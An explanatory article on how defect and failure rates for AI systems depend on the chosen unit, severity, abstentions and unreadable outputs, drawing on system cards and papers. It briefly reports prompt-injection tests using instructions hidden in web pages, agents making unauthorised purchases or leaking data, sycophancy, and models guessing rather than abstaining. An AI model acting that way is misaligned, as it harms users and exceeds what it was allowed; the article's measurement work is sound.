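# Reporting defect rates for AI systems: denominators, severity and repair cost

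## Defects, failures and the parts of a defect rate

A defect rate is the number of faulty results divided by some measure of how much a process produced. Manufacturers have long used defect rates to judge batches of goods, and people who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems use them for letters, summaries, code and answers to questions. The numerator depends on what the evaluator counts as a defect and how serious a defect must be to be included. The denominator depends on the cases the evaluator chose to examine and on the unit, which might be a sentence, a letter, a conversation or an hour of service.

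Reports of a headline percentage usually leave out what counted as a defect and which outputs were tested. "A third of outputs contain a defect" could describe a system that misplaces a comma in a third of the letters it writes, or one that gives dangerous advice in reply to a third of the hardest questions its testers could devise.

### Defect, failure and fault

Suppose a housing association uses a language model to draft letters to its tenants. One draft gives the date of a repair visit as 3 April, but the booking is for 4 March. An editor compares the draft with the booking, corrects the date and posts the letter.

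A defect is a point at which one output falls short of a stated requirement. The draft had a defect because its date did not match the booking, as required. This still counts as a defect in the model's output, even though the editor removed it a minute later. A failure is a use in which the person does not get the service required, after any review and repair that use includes. This use was not a failure, because the tenant received a correct letter. If the editor had missed the date and the tenant had waited at home on the wrong day, the same defect would have led to a failure.

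The wrong date may come from a fault, which is a cause inside the system that can produce many defects. Perhaps the booking software writes 4 March in the American order, as 03/04, and the model reads the first number as the day. Every letter about a visit in the first twelve days of a month is then at risk, while letters about later visits come out right because a number above 12 cannot be a month. If forty letters have wrong dates for this reason, the association has forty defects from one fault. An editor can correct the letters one at a time, or a programmer can change the date format once. The number of defects a fault produces depends on how often people's requests trigger it, which is one reason a count of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate.

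A failure can also occur without a defect. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of conference slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, defines a service failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. This can happen because the system does not comply with its specification, or because the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for. If the association's list of requirements does not mention language, a flawless English letter to a tenant who reads only Polish passes every check. The tenant still misses the visit, and a count of defects against that list will not include this failure.

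Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies this older idea of failure to language models. He says that a failure occurs when the system does not provide the required service under the specified conditions, and that anyone who claims a failure rate has to state which failures it covers. He also distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one occurred. The grader, whether a person, an automated test or another model, can miss real failures and mark acceptable outputs as wrong.

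Defects also differ in severity and repair cost. Severity is how much harm a defect does if nobody corrects it. Zhao's examples range from an awkward phrase through an unresolved request to materially incorrect advice, and he argues that these should not automatically receive the same treatment. Repair cost is the time or money needed to bring one defective output up to the requirement. Severity and repair cost do not always rise together. A wrong date in a letter may lose a tenant a day's wages but take an editor five seconds to fix, while a rambling but accurate letter does little harm and may take ten minutes to put right.

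Published work does not use these words consistently. In computing, the fault usually comes first. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which an activated fault becomes an error in the system's internal state, and the error propagates until it causes a failure. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, reverses the order. It defines a failure as a loss of the ability to perform as required, which results in a fault, the condition in which the item is left. That order makes sense for a pump that wears out, but it fits a language model less well, since the misreading of dates was in the system from the first day.

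The meaning of "defect" also varies. ERA's *Defect*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition in the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. A defect there is a nonconformity related to an intended or specified use, with a note that the distinction between "defect" and "nonconformity" has legal connotations in questions of liability. An American spelling in a letter that should follow British house style is clearly a nonconformity, but people could disagree about whether it is also a defect in this narrower sense. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every nonconformity in the same hundred letters and still publish different defect counts.

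### Three measures from manufacturing

Industrial inspection uses "defect" in the broad sense of any shortfall from a stated requirement. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a military standard known as MIL-STD-105E, gave contractors rules for deciding from a sample whether to accept a whole batch. It defines a defect as any nonconformance of a unit with specified requirements, and a "defective" as a unit that contains one or more defects. The unit is the thing inspected. It may be a single article, a pair, a length or an operation, and it need not be the unit in which the supplier sells or ships. The standard's list of applications includes services, administrative procedures, and data or records as well as hardware, so it would have covered a drafted letter.

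The Department of Defense derived two rates from these definitions and told contractors to use one or the other. Defects per hundred units is the number of defects divided by the number of units inspected, times one hundred. Percent defective is the number of defective units divided by the number of units inspected, times one hundred. A letter with four mistakes counts as four defects in the first rate and one defective unit in the second.

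The military later withdrew the standard, but Vandenbemden (2026) traces the current American and international standards back to it. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) keeps both rates under newer names, the percentage of nonconforming items and the number of nonconformities per 100 items. It models nonconforming items with the binomial distribution, which describes how many of a fixed number of items fall into one of two classes, and nonconformities with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts with no fixed upper limit.

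A third measure, defects per opportunity, is common in Six Sigma, a family of methods for reducing defects in industrial processes. An opportunity is a place where a defect could occur. *Six Sigma Measurements* (2012), course slides from Florida International University, defines defects per unit as D/U and defects per opportunity as D/(U × O), where D is the number of defects, U is the number of units and O is the number of opportunities in each unit.

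In a hypothetical example, a grader checks 100 drafted letters against ten requirements each, such as the right name, address, date and sum owed. Each requirement in each letter is one opportunity for a defect. The grader finds 50 defects, all in 20 of the letters.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per unit | 50 ÷ 100 | 0.5 |
| Defects per opportunity | 50 ÷ (100 × 10) | 5% |
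| Share of units with at least one defect | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |

All three results correctly describe the same letters. The system's supplier might prefer to advertise that it meets 95% of requirements, and a critic might prefer to write that one letter in five is defective. It would be false to read 0.5 defects per letter as "half of all letters are defective", because defects per unit is an average. It can rise above 1 when outputs are long or have many requirements.

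The share of defective units depends on how the defects cluster, so it can't be calculated from the other two measures alone. Fifty defects could sit in as few as five letters, with all ten requirements broken in each, or be spread over fifty letters with one in each. The share of defective letters could lie anywhere from 5% to 50% while defects per unit stayed at 0.5 and defects per opportunity at 5%. The FIU slides give a conversion for defects that fall at random across units, in which the share of units with no defect is *e* to the power of minus the defects per unit. For the letters this gives *e*^−0.5, or about 61% clean and 39% defective, nearly twice the 20% that the grader found.

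FIU lists random scatter of defects as an assumption, and a language model can easily violate it. A model that has misread a booking may give the wrong date, the wrong weekday and the wrong deadline for changing the appointment, all in one letter. Anyone who wants the share of defective outputs therefore has to count those outputs directly.

A weakness of defects per opportunity is that the evaluator decides how many opportunities there are. If the grader of the letters adds ten more requirements that no letter breaks, such as being in English or fitting on two pages, the rate drops from 5% to 2.5% even though no letter has improved. The other two measures do not change. Even when the requirements are chosen honestly, a long list makes the percentage small. One row in the FIU slides has 74 defects in 80 units with 60 opportunities each, which is almost one defect per unit but only 1.5% per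 opportunity.

Dividing defects by opportunities allows a comparison between simple and complicated products, but the arithmetic requires care. Minitab's *Using DPU, DPO, and DPMO to assess defects*, a help page from a maker of statistical software, works through a sample of 50 printing orders. Each order has four opportunities for a defect, since it can be incorrect, damaged or incomplete, or contain a typo. Inspectors find seven defects in six orders, so 12% of orders are defective, and there are 0.14 defects per order and 0.035 per opportunity. The page scales the rate per opportunity up to 35,000 defects per million opportunities, then concludes that a million orders will generate 35,000 defects. This switches the denominator from opportunities to orders. A million orders contain four million opportunities, so they would generate 140,000 defects, four times the page's figure.

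### From defective outputs to failing systems

A more serious mistake is to report the share of draft outputs with some correctable defect as the system-wide failure rate, which is the share of all uses, under stated conditions, that end in failure.

In the housing association's batch of 100 drafts, 20% are defective. Suppose the editor reads all 100 and fully corrects 19 of the 20 defective ones, but misses a wrong date in the last, so one tenant waits at home on the wrong day. If the other 99 get what they need, the system-wide failure rate is 1%, and a report that the system "fails 20% of the time" overstates it twentyfold.

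If there is no editor and the software posts each draft as the model wrote it, all 20 defective letters reach tenants. If each has a wrong date that sends someone home for nothing, the failure rate is 20%, and the earlier sentence that was wrong is now correct. If the defects are all lapses of house style, perhaps no tenant is worse off and the failure rate is zero. The drafts alone are not enough to determine which rate applies. Zhao makes the general point that response accuracy alone cannot establish the reliability of a workflow that involves retrieval, tools or human review.

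That point also limits what a vendor may claim from the 1%. The figure measures the model and the editor together, on letters that the editor had time to read, so it doesn't justify dismissing the editor. It also leaves out the time spent on corrections, which could be a minute or half an hour per corrected letter. If every correction took as long as writing the letter from scratch, the tenants would notice no difference, but the association would have saved no writing time on a fifth of its letters.

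To use a published defect rate, a reader has to find out what the evaluators counted as a defect, the minimum severity they included, who or what did the grading, which unit they divided by, and how they picked the cases. The reader also has to find out whether they counted defects before or after review, and what the repairs cost.

Zhao makes several of these choices explicit in an example claim about a language model that answers customers' billing questions. The unit is one billing-dispute conversation. The operator accepts a given version of the service only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a failure of severity 3 or higher is below 2.5%. This bound is a cautious estimate that allows for chance variation in the sample. Failures at that level might include materially wrong billing guidance or a false report that the dispute is resolved. The 2.5% is hypothetical,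 and Zhao does not recommend it as a standard.

Before anyone can count failures against this claim, Zhao also requires the specification to state whether handing the customer over to a human is an acceptable ending, and how to classify a conversation that the customer abandons. Assessors who answer these questions differently can get different failure rates from the same transcripts, even if none of them makes a mistake.

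## Choosing the unit to divide by

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims are 23% more likely to be factually correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but that its responses contain a factual error only 3% less often. Both figures come from a test on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI explains the gap by noting that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response, so each response has more chances to contain an error.

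Suppose GPT-5.4 made ten claims per response, one of them wrong on average. If GPT-5.5 cut the share of wrong claims by 23%, from 10% to 7.7%, but made an average of 12.5 claims per response, the average response would still contain about one wrong claim (12.5 × 0.077 = 0.96). Someone who looks up single facts would get a wrong one 23% less often, but someone who pastes whole responses into a briefing would have about as much to correct as before.

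The example assumes that OpenAI meant 23% fewer wrong claims. OpenAI's wording literally means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, which is possible only if at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct.

### From claims to responses

If every claim has the same chance *p* of being wrong, a response makes *n* claims, and the errors are independent of each other, then

P(at least one defect) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

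If each of the *n* claims in a response has probability *p* of being wrong, each has probability 1 − *p* of being right. Multiplying these probabilities gives (1 − *p*)^*n*, the probability that all *n* claims are right, so the probability of at least one defect is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The same arithmetic works for replies within a conversation, steps within a task or requests from one user.

| Claims per response | 0.1% of claims wrong | 1% of claims wrong | 5% of claims wrong |
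|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

Even if a developer reduces errors to 1% of claims, nearly two-thirds of hundred-claim research summaries will still contain at least one error. The FIU conversion from defects per unit gives nearly the same results when *p* is small and relies on the same assumption.

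Independence means that one wrong claim doesn't change the probability that the next is wrong. Language models' errors are often not independent, as in the example of the misread booking. Without independence, and with responses of equal length, the share of defective responses can be anywhere from *p*, if the errors fill as few responses as possible, to *np*, if no response has more than one error.

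If each response makes eight claims and 10% of all claims are wrong, the share of responses with at least one error can be anywhere from 10% to 80%. It is 57% if errors are independent, and lower if they cluster in certain responses. For example, if 30% of claims are wrong on the hardest fifth of questions and 5% on the rest, the overall rate is still 10%, but only 46% of responses contain an error.

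Uneven length has a similar effect. If half the responses make two claims and half make fourteen, the average is still eight, but the share with an error is 48%, because many of the errors fall together in the long responses. Using an average length in the formula therefore tends to overestimate the share of responses with an error.

### Claims and responses in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI published enough numbers with GPT-5 in August 2025 for outsiders to try the formula on realistic requests. In the test described in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), models with web browsing answered prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. Another language model then identified the factual claims in each response and checked them for minor and major errors. The claim-level rate is the percentage of claims with an error of either kind. The response-level rate is the percentage of responses with at least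 one claim containing a major error.

OpenAI's chart of the results also gives the number of correct claims per response, which is 7.2 for gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3, the older reasoning model that gpt-5-thinking replaced. Dividing this number by the share of claims that are correct gives the total number of claims per response, which for o3 is 7.7 ÷ 0.873, or about 8.8. The third and fourth columns below are calculated from OpenAI's numbers, and the others are its published results.

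| Model | Incorrect claims | Claims per response | Responses with any incorrect claim, if errors were independent | Responses with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the error rate fell by 65% per claim and by 78% per response. If errors were independent and every error counted, the formula would predict a smaller drop per response than per claim, with the share of defective responses falling by only 58%, from 70% to 29%. Since the published drop is larger, either major errors fell more steeply than minor ones or the remaining errors cluster more tightly within responses.

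Severity and clustering must also explain the gap between o3's estimated 70% and its published 22%. OpenAI's figures don't show how much each contributes, but they set some limits. If o3's errors were independent, a little over a fifth of its wrong claims would have to be major to produce 22%. If every wrong claim were major, each defective response would have to contain about five wrong claims on average. It is implausible that all of gpt-5-thinking's wrong claims were major, because each defective response would then need seven of them, and the average response makes only seven or eight claims in all, so a good share of its errors were almost certainly minor.

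The choice of unit also changes how the two older models rank. o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o by claim (12.7% against 12.9%) but slightly worse by response (22.0% against 20.6%). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but o3's extra claim per response would also raise its per-response rate relative to its per-claim rate.

Journalists can easily confuse the two units. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), a launch-day news article, took the 9.6% of claims that gpt-5-main got wrong and concluded that "roughly one in 10 responses" could contain hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact). This estimate happens to be close to the 11.6% of responses with a major error. When minor errors are included, the formula's estimate is that nearly half of responses contain an error.

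A rate per claim suits a person who will rely on one statement at a time, or a developer who wants to compare models that write at different lengths. However, someone has to decide what counts as a claim. In OpenAI's test a language model did this, and human checkers agreed with it 75% of the time on whether the extracted claims were true. That check covers the numerator but not how the grading model divided responses into claims, which sets the denominator. A model can also lower its rate by padding its answers with safe, obvious facts, and a model that declines to answer makes no claims to count.

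A rate per response suits a person who has to accept or reject whole answers. It gives a one-line reply and a ten-page memo the same weight, which favours short answers, and it counts an answer with five errors the same as an answer with one.

Some tests favour long answers instead. HealthBench, a set of health conversations, awards points for each useful thing a response contains, and longer answers have more chances to earn them. OpenAI therefore began deducting points for length in its card for GPT-5.5. Before the deduction, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1. GPT-5.1's answers were about 45% longer, and after the deduction it scored 50.9 while GPT-5 scored 57.7.

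OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2, still reports the pair of measures from August. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), the announcement from the same day, gives only a response-level result. With web search, 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers were free of errors, up from 91.2% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI cautions in the announcement that error rates per claim are far lower, since most responses contain many claims.

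OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) again reports both units, but it counts responses with any factual error, whereas the August 2025 test counted only those with major errors. The factuality section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the most recent of these documents, reports whether a response has any error and whether it repeats the error a user had flagged, but gives no rate per claim.

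These changes make comparisons between cards risky even when the labels match. Aigazine, a news site and a weak source for such figures, reports that in the GPT-5.2 card, GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. In August the figures for that model were 4.5% and 4.8%. If Aigazine copied the chart correctly, the share of wrong claims fell by about three-quarters while the share of responses with a major error rose by about half, so the prompts, the grader or the settings must have differed a lot.

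### Tasks, conversations and repeated attempts

For an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a job over many steps, the task is a better unit than the response. A manager deciding whether to hand over a job needs to know the share of tasks that end badly. An agent may correct a wrong step before it matters, or it may take fifty correct steps and still email the wrong customer. The main problem with counting tasks is that a five-minute task and a five-hour task count the same, so a supplier could improve its rate by splitting large jobs into small ones.

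The rate also depends on which tasks are in the denominator. For its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces and counted harmful side effects such as data leaks and unauthorised purchases. Without a policy telling it when to ask for approval, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an overall rate of 18.8%, but its rate for unauthorised transactions alone was 38.0%. One kind of side effect can't occur in a larger share of the same tasks than all kinds together, so OpenAI must have calculated the second rate over a smaller set, presumably the tasks that gave the agent a chance to spend money.

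For customer service, the natural unit is usually the conversation, as in Zhao's billing example, because the customer wants the dispute resolved and doesn't care how many replies it takes. A rate per reply can make such a service look better than it is. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would be flagged as potential harassment, before any safeguards outside the model. Under the formula, a conversation with twenty replies would have a 1.1% chance of containing at least one flagged reply. The true figure is probably lower, because a hostile exchange is likely to produce several flagged replies in the same conversation.

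OpenAI's mental-health tests for GPT-5.5 use long conversations with simulated users and report the share of the model's messages that comply with its safety policy. If one reply in twenty is harmful, the score is therefore 95%. A parent who wants to know how likely a child is to see a harmful reply would need the share of conversations that contain one.

Conversations are a flawed unit because users decide where they begin and end. A customer who gets a useless answer may close the window and start again. If the third try succeeds, the log contains two failed conversations and one successful one, even though the customer had a single problem and eventually solved it.

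When someone is trying to make a system fail, the evaluator also has to count attempts. For the Astra card, the security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in web pages, files and other material could lead the model into harmful actions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, the success rates per attempt would be about 0.6% and 2.1%. An attacker can easily keep trying, so the rate over many attempts is the better guide for a company defending itself.

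### Users, hours and a routing bug

A rate per user measures the share of users a problem reached, which matters to a company deciding whom to notify or compensate. It needs a stated period, because almost any defect will eventually reach almost everyone who keeps using the product. The rate also depends on how much people use the product, since a programmer who sends 500 requests a day has far more exposure than someone who asks for a recipe once a week.

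Some rates reported for groups of users are based on counts of responses. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users. These figures come from a random sample of the model's responses, so they give heavy users more weight and don't show how many people received fewer sycophantic answers.

Hours of operation suit a system that runs continuously, such as the always-on agents that OpenAI added to its Astra card in late September 2026. Even when tasks have no clear beginning or end, an operator can count incidents per thousand hours and use that rate to decide how many people to keep on call. But an hour at three in the morning may contain a hundredth of the work of an hour at noon, so a system can appear to improve only because fewer people used it.

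Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives figures for one fault in several of these units. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began misrouting some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. The bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines caused many more short requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

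Over the whole period, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' cloud services. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

These figures can all be true. At 0.8% per request, a user who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouting if each request were independent. At 16%, a user would have had a 29% chance after only two requests. The 16% is also a rate per request, which Anthropic counted over one hour. Someone could have made the bug look smaller by quoting only the 0.8%, or larger by quoting only the 30%.

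The requests weren't independent, however. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 requests each and 0.8% of the requests, or 400, are misrouted. If the errors are independent, they affect about 330 people, most of them once. At the same 0.8% rate per request, errors in runs of ten affect no more than 40 people, but each of them has ten requests in a row handled by the wrong server.

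The second pattern is much worse for a programmer, because ten poor suggestions in a row can ruin an afternoon's work, while one among fifty is only a nuisance. Stickiness concentrates a given number of misrouted requests on fewer users, so the 30% of users who had at least one doesn't show how badly the worst-affected fared. It would help to report also how many users had, say, ten or more misrouted messages. Anthropic does say that some users were affected more severely and that others saw normal performance throughout, which made the complaints confusing and contradictory.

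Anthropic's percentages measure the share of requests exposed to a fault. They are not strictly defect rates, because some misrouted requests may still have received good answers. Anthropic says its evaluations failed to catch the degradation partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes.

### A primary and a secondary unit

A workable rule is to use whatever a person accepts or rejects in one decision as the primary unit. This is a letter for the housing association's editor, a conversation for a billing department, and a claim for someone checking a single date. If one serious defect spoils the whole unit, the primary rate should be the share of units with at least one serious defect.

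The secondary unit depends on what the primary rate leaves out. An evaluator who wants to find the causes of defects should add a smaller unit, such as a claim or a requirement. If the same people use the system repeatedly, a larger unit such as the user will show whether a few of them bear most of the harm. It also helps to publish the average number of small units in each large one, as OpenAI did with its count of correct claims, because readers cannot attempt to convert between the rates without it.

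Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose units in much the same way in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. They tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, and divided each patient's care into up to six phases, from the first examinations to follow-up after treatment. Each phase of a patient's care was one unit, which made 941 units. The researchers wrote 17,688 criteria for them, or about 19 per unit.

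One evaluation of models on cancer-care decisions counted omissions and errors per criterion. In the first phase, when doctors decide which examinations to order, the models left out 33.4% of the required decisions and got 0.3% wrong. In staging, when doctors classify how far the cancer has spread, the models left out 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong. Developers can use this difference to choose a fix. A checklist might help with forgotten examinations, but a model that attempts the classification and misapplies the rules needs a different fix.

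For safety, Zhang and colleagues reported the percentage of patient-phase units with at least one unmet safety criterion. This is closer to what a hospital needs to know, because a doctor acts on the advice as a whole, and one unsafe recommendation can injure a patient however many other criteria the advice meets. The percentage can give a very different impression from the mean safety score. The Instruct version of Qwen3.6-27B had a mean safety score of 78.8 out of 100 in staging, yet 91.5% of its staging units had at least one unmet safety criterion. In diagnosis, its mean score was 95.5, and 19.6% of units had at least one.

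The staging result is also higher than the formula would suggest. The units average about 4.5 safety criteria, and if the score is roughly the share of criteria met, a little over 21% went unmet. If violations were independent, about 66% of units would have at least one. Clustering can't explain the excess, because it would lower the share of units with a violation.

Staging units may have more safety criteria than average, and about ten would be enough to reach 91.5%. Or one criterion may fail for nearly every patient and the others rarely fail, which would put a violation in almost every unit and still leave the average score near 80. In that case, a single change to the model's instructions might remove most of the violations. To find out which explanation is right, a developer would have to check the safety results for each criterion.

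## Deciding which cases are counted

After choosing a unit, an evaluator has to decide which units to count, such as whether to include cases where a model declines a question, returns an answer that the grading software can't read, or breaks the rules of the test to get a right answer. The choice of test requests also matters, because the defect rate on unusually hard requests can be many times the rate in ordinary use.

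### Questions the model declines to answer

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. It sorts the responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in which the model gives no specific answer. The first three rows below are OpenAI's results, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

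| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI argues that ranking models by accuracy encourages guessing. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, while one that answers "I don't know" scores nothing.

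A person who plans to ask many such questions needs the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, which is 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for the other model. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have needs the share of attempted answers that are wrong. By that measure gpt-5-thinking-mini has a much smaller lead, and more than half of its answers are wrong. The last row shows how often each model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

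Evaluators call more than one of these measures the "hallucination rate". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model had an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 49% on SimpleQA. These add up to 95%, so both must be shares of all questions, and the model abstained on the remaining 5% or so.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a different denominator. Their benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. They define the hallucination rate as

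wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partially correct answers + abstentions)

This formula excludes correct answers from the denominator, so the ChatGPT model with a 49% hallucination rate on SimpleQA would have a rate of about 91% (49 ÷ 54) on the same answers.

Jackson and colleagues report that GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of their questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate covers only the 61% of questions that GPT-5 did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions (0.81 × 0.61), not 81%.

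With this denominator, a model's hallucination rate can rise when the model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 20 wrong answers ÷ 60 questions not answered correctly, or 33%. A new version correctly answers 30 of the questions that the old one declined, and nothing else changes. Only 30 questions are now not answered correctly, so the hallucination rate rises to 20 ÷ 30, or 67%.

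Something similar happened on a smaller scale with two of Anthropic's models. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the benchmark, found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%. Wrong answers as a share of all questions rose from 22.0% to 23.8%, an increase of less than two points, compared with nine points for the published hallucination rate.

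Artificial Analysis described the 72.6% as the share of questions Fable 5.1 attempted among those it did not get right. But the model attempted 93.4% of all questions, which would make that share 80%. Partially correct answers presumably explain the difference, because they are attempts but the formula does not count them as wrong.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 and has a hallucination rate of 11%. These two numbers imply that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% of questions wrongly. Someone who can look up the questions a model declines to answer would probably prefer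 Carbon, while someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer Fable 5.1.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate in the current edition, at 4%. It is not among the top three by net score, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly. The net score also has a weakness, because it does not penalize abstentions. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

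Whether an abstention is a defect depends on the requirement. If the housing association requires a finished letter, the model's reply that it can't find the booking is a defect, and the editor has to write the letter. If the association requires only that no letter contain a wrong date, the same reply is not a defect. If evaluators publish separate counts of right, partially right, wrong and declined answers, readers can apply their own requirements.

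Safety refusals complicate the count further when a second model answers instead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a fallback that can route messages flagged as unsafe to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, about 8% of tasks went to Opus 4.8, and those answers counted toward Fable 5's scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

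The scores with fallback measure the combined service a customer gets, and the scores without fallback measure Fable 5 alone. The distinction matters most in biology and cybersecurity, where Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly every question, so the combined scores mostly reflect Opus 4.8.

### Outputs the grader cannot read

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) gave models a passage of evidence and asked them to decide whether claims containing numbers were true, returning each verdict in a fixed format that a program could read. In one test, the researchers altered the numbers in true Spanish claims to make them false. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, returned a readable verdict on only 175 of the 717 altered claims.

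Of those 175 verdicts, 129 (73.71%) were right. If the 542 unreadable outputs count as errors, accuracy falls to 17.99%. The defect rate is therefore 26% if the evaluator drops the unreadable outputs and 82% if the evaluator counts them as errors.

Aarnes and Setty conclude that the true accuracy lies between the two figures. This holds only if the model was no better on the claims with unreadable outputs than on the rest. If all 542 unreadable outputs contained the right verdict, the accuracy would be 94%.

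The evidence is mixed on whether unreadable outputs are mostly bad ones. The Spanish results give some support to the idea. The model's output was unreadable for 75.6% of the claims that the researchers had changed from true to false, but for only 42.5% of those that were false from the start. Another of their tests, which used a longer prompt with worked examples, suggests otherwise. The grading program rejected 3,599 of 6,175 outputs, and 96.8% of the rejected ones contained a valid verdict, usually followed by an explanation.

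A more lenient program, which accepted the first verdict it found, reduced the share of unreadable outputs from 58.3% to 1.9%, and accuracy rose from 85.68% to 90.17%. For accuracy to rise that much, about 93% of the recovered verdicts must have been right, so the answers the strict program rejected were more accurate on average than those it accepted. But accuracy fell from 79% to 71.5% on true claims that the researchers had reworded without changing their meaning.

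How researchers count unreadable outputs can reverse a comparison between models. Aarnes and Setty also trained a version of Qwen3-8B on altered claims and tested it against the original on 750 English items. The original model gave no readable verdict on 281 of them, while the trained version always gave one.

| Items counted | Original model's accuracy | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
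| Each model's readable verdicts | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| The 469 items on which both gave readable verdicts | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| All 750, with unreadable verdicts counted as wrong | 59.6% | 93.2% |

The original model scores two points higher than the trained model when only readable verdicts are counted, but 34 points lower when all 750 items are counted. On the items that both models answered, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Aarnes and Setty reasonably describe the training's benefit on this test as better coverage, with no clear change in accuracy.

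An unreadable output is a defect if another program has to act on the verdict, but if a person will read the verdict, a strict format check counts defects that no user would notice. In either case the evaluator should publish the number of unreadable outputs, since 73.71% means little to a reader who doesn't know that it covers a quarter of the items.

An answer can also be missing because the evaluator's length limit cut the response off. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave three Qwen models 150 mathematics problems each and limited every response to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Of the 450 responses, 49 reached the limit before giving a final answer.

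Their automatic scorer marked 77 of the 450 responses as not correct, a rate of 17%. The 49 unfinished responses made up nearly two-thirds of these. Without them, the rate is 28 out of 401, or 7%. None of the 750 responses to multiple-choice science questions at the same limit was unfinished, so a single overall error rate would have mixed two different problems.

Yang and Hou also tested two DeepSeek models on the mathematics problems. Five of the models' 300 responses hit the token limit when it was 2,048, and none did at 8,192. With the higher limit, the scorer marked three of those five as right and two as wrong. Five responses are too few to give a reliable rate, but the two wrong answers are a reason not to assume that an unfinished answer would have been right.

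If the product has the same limit as the test, its users will also get unfinished answers, so these belong in the defect rate. If only the test has the limit, it is better to raise it and rerun those cases. Yang and Hou recommend reporting the number of responses that ended without an answer alongside accuracy. Developers can then see how many defects a longer limit might fix and how many require a better answer.

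### Runs that break the rules

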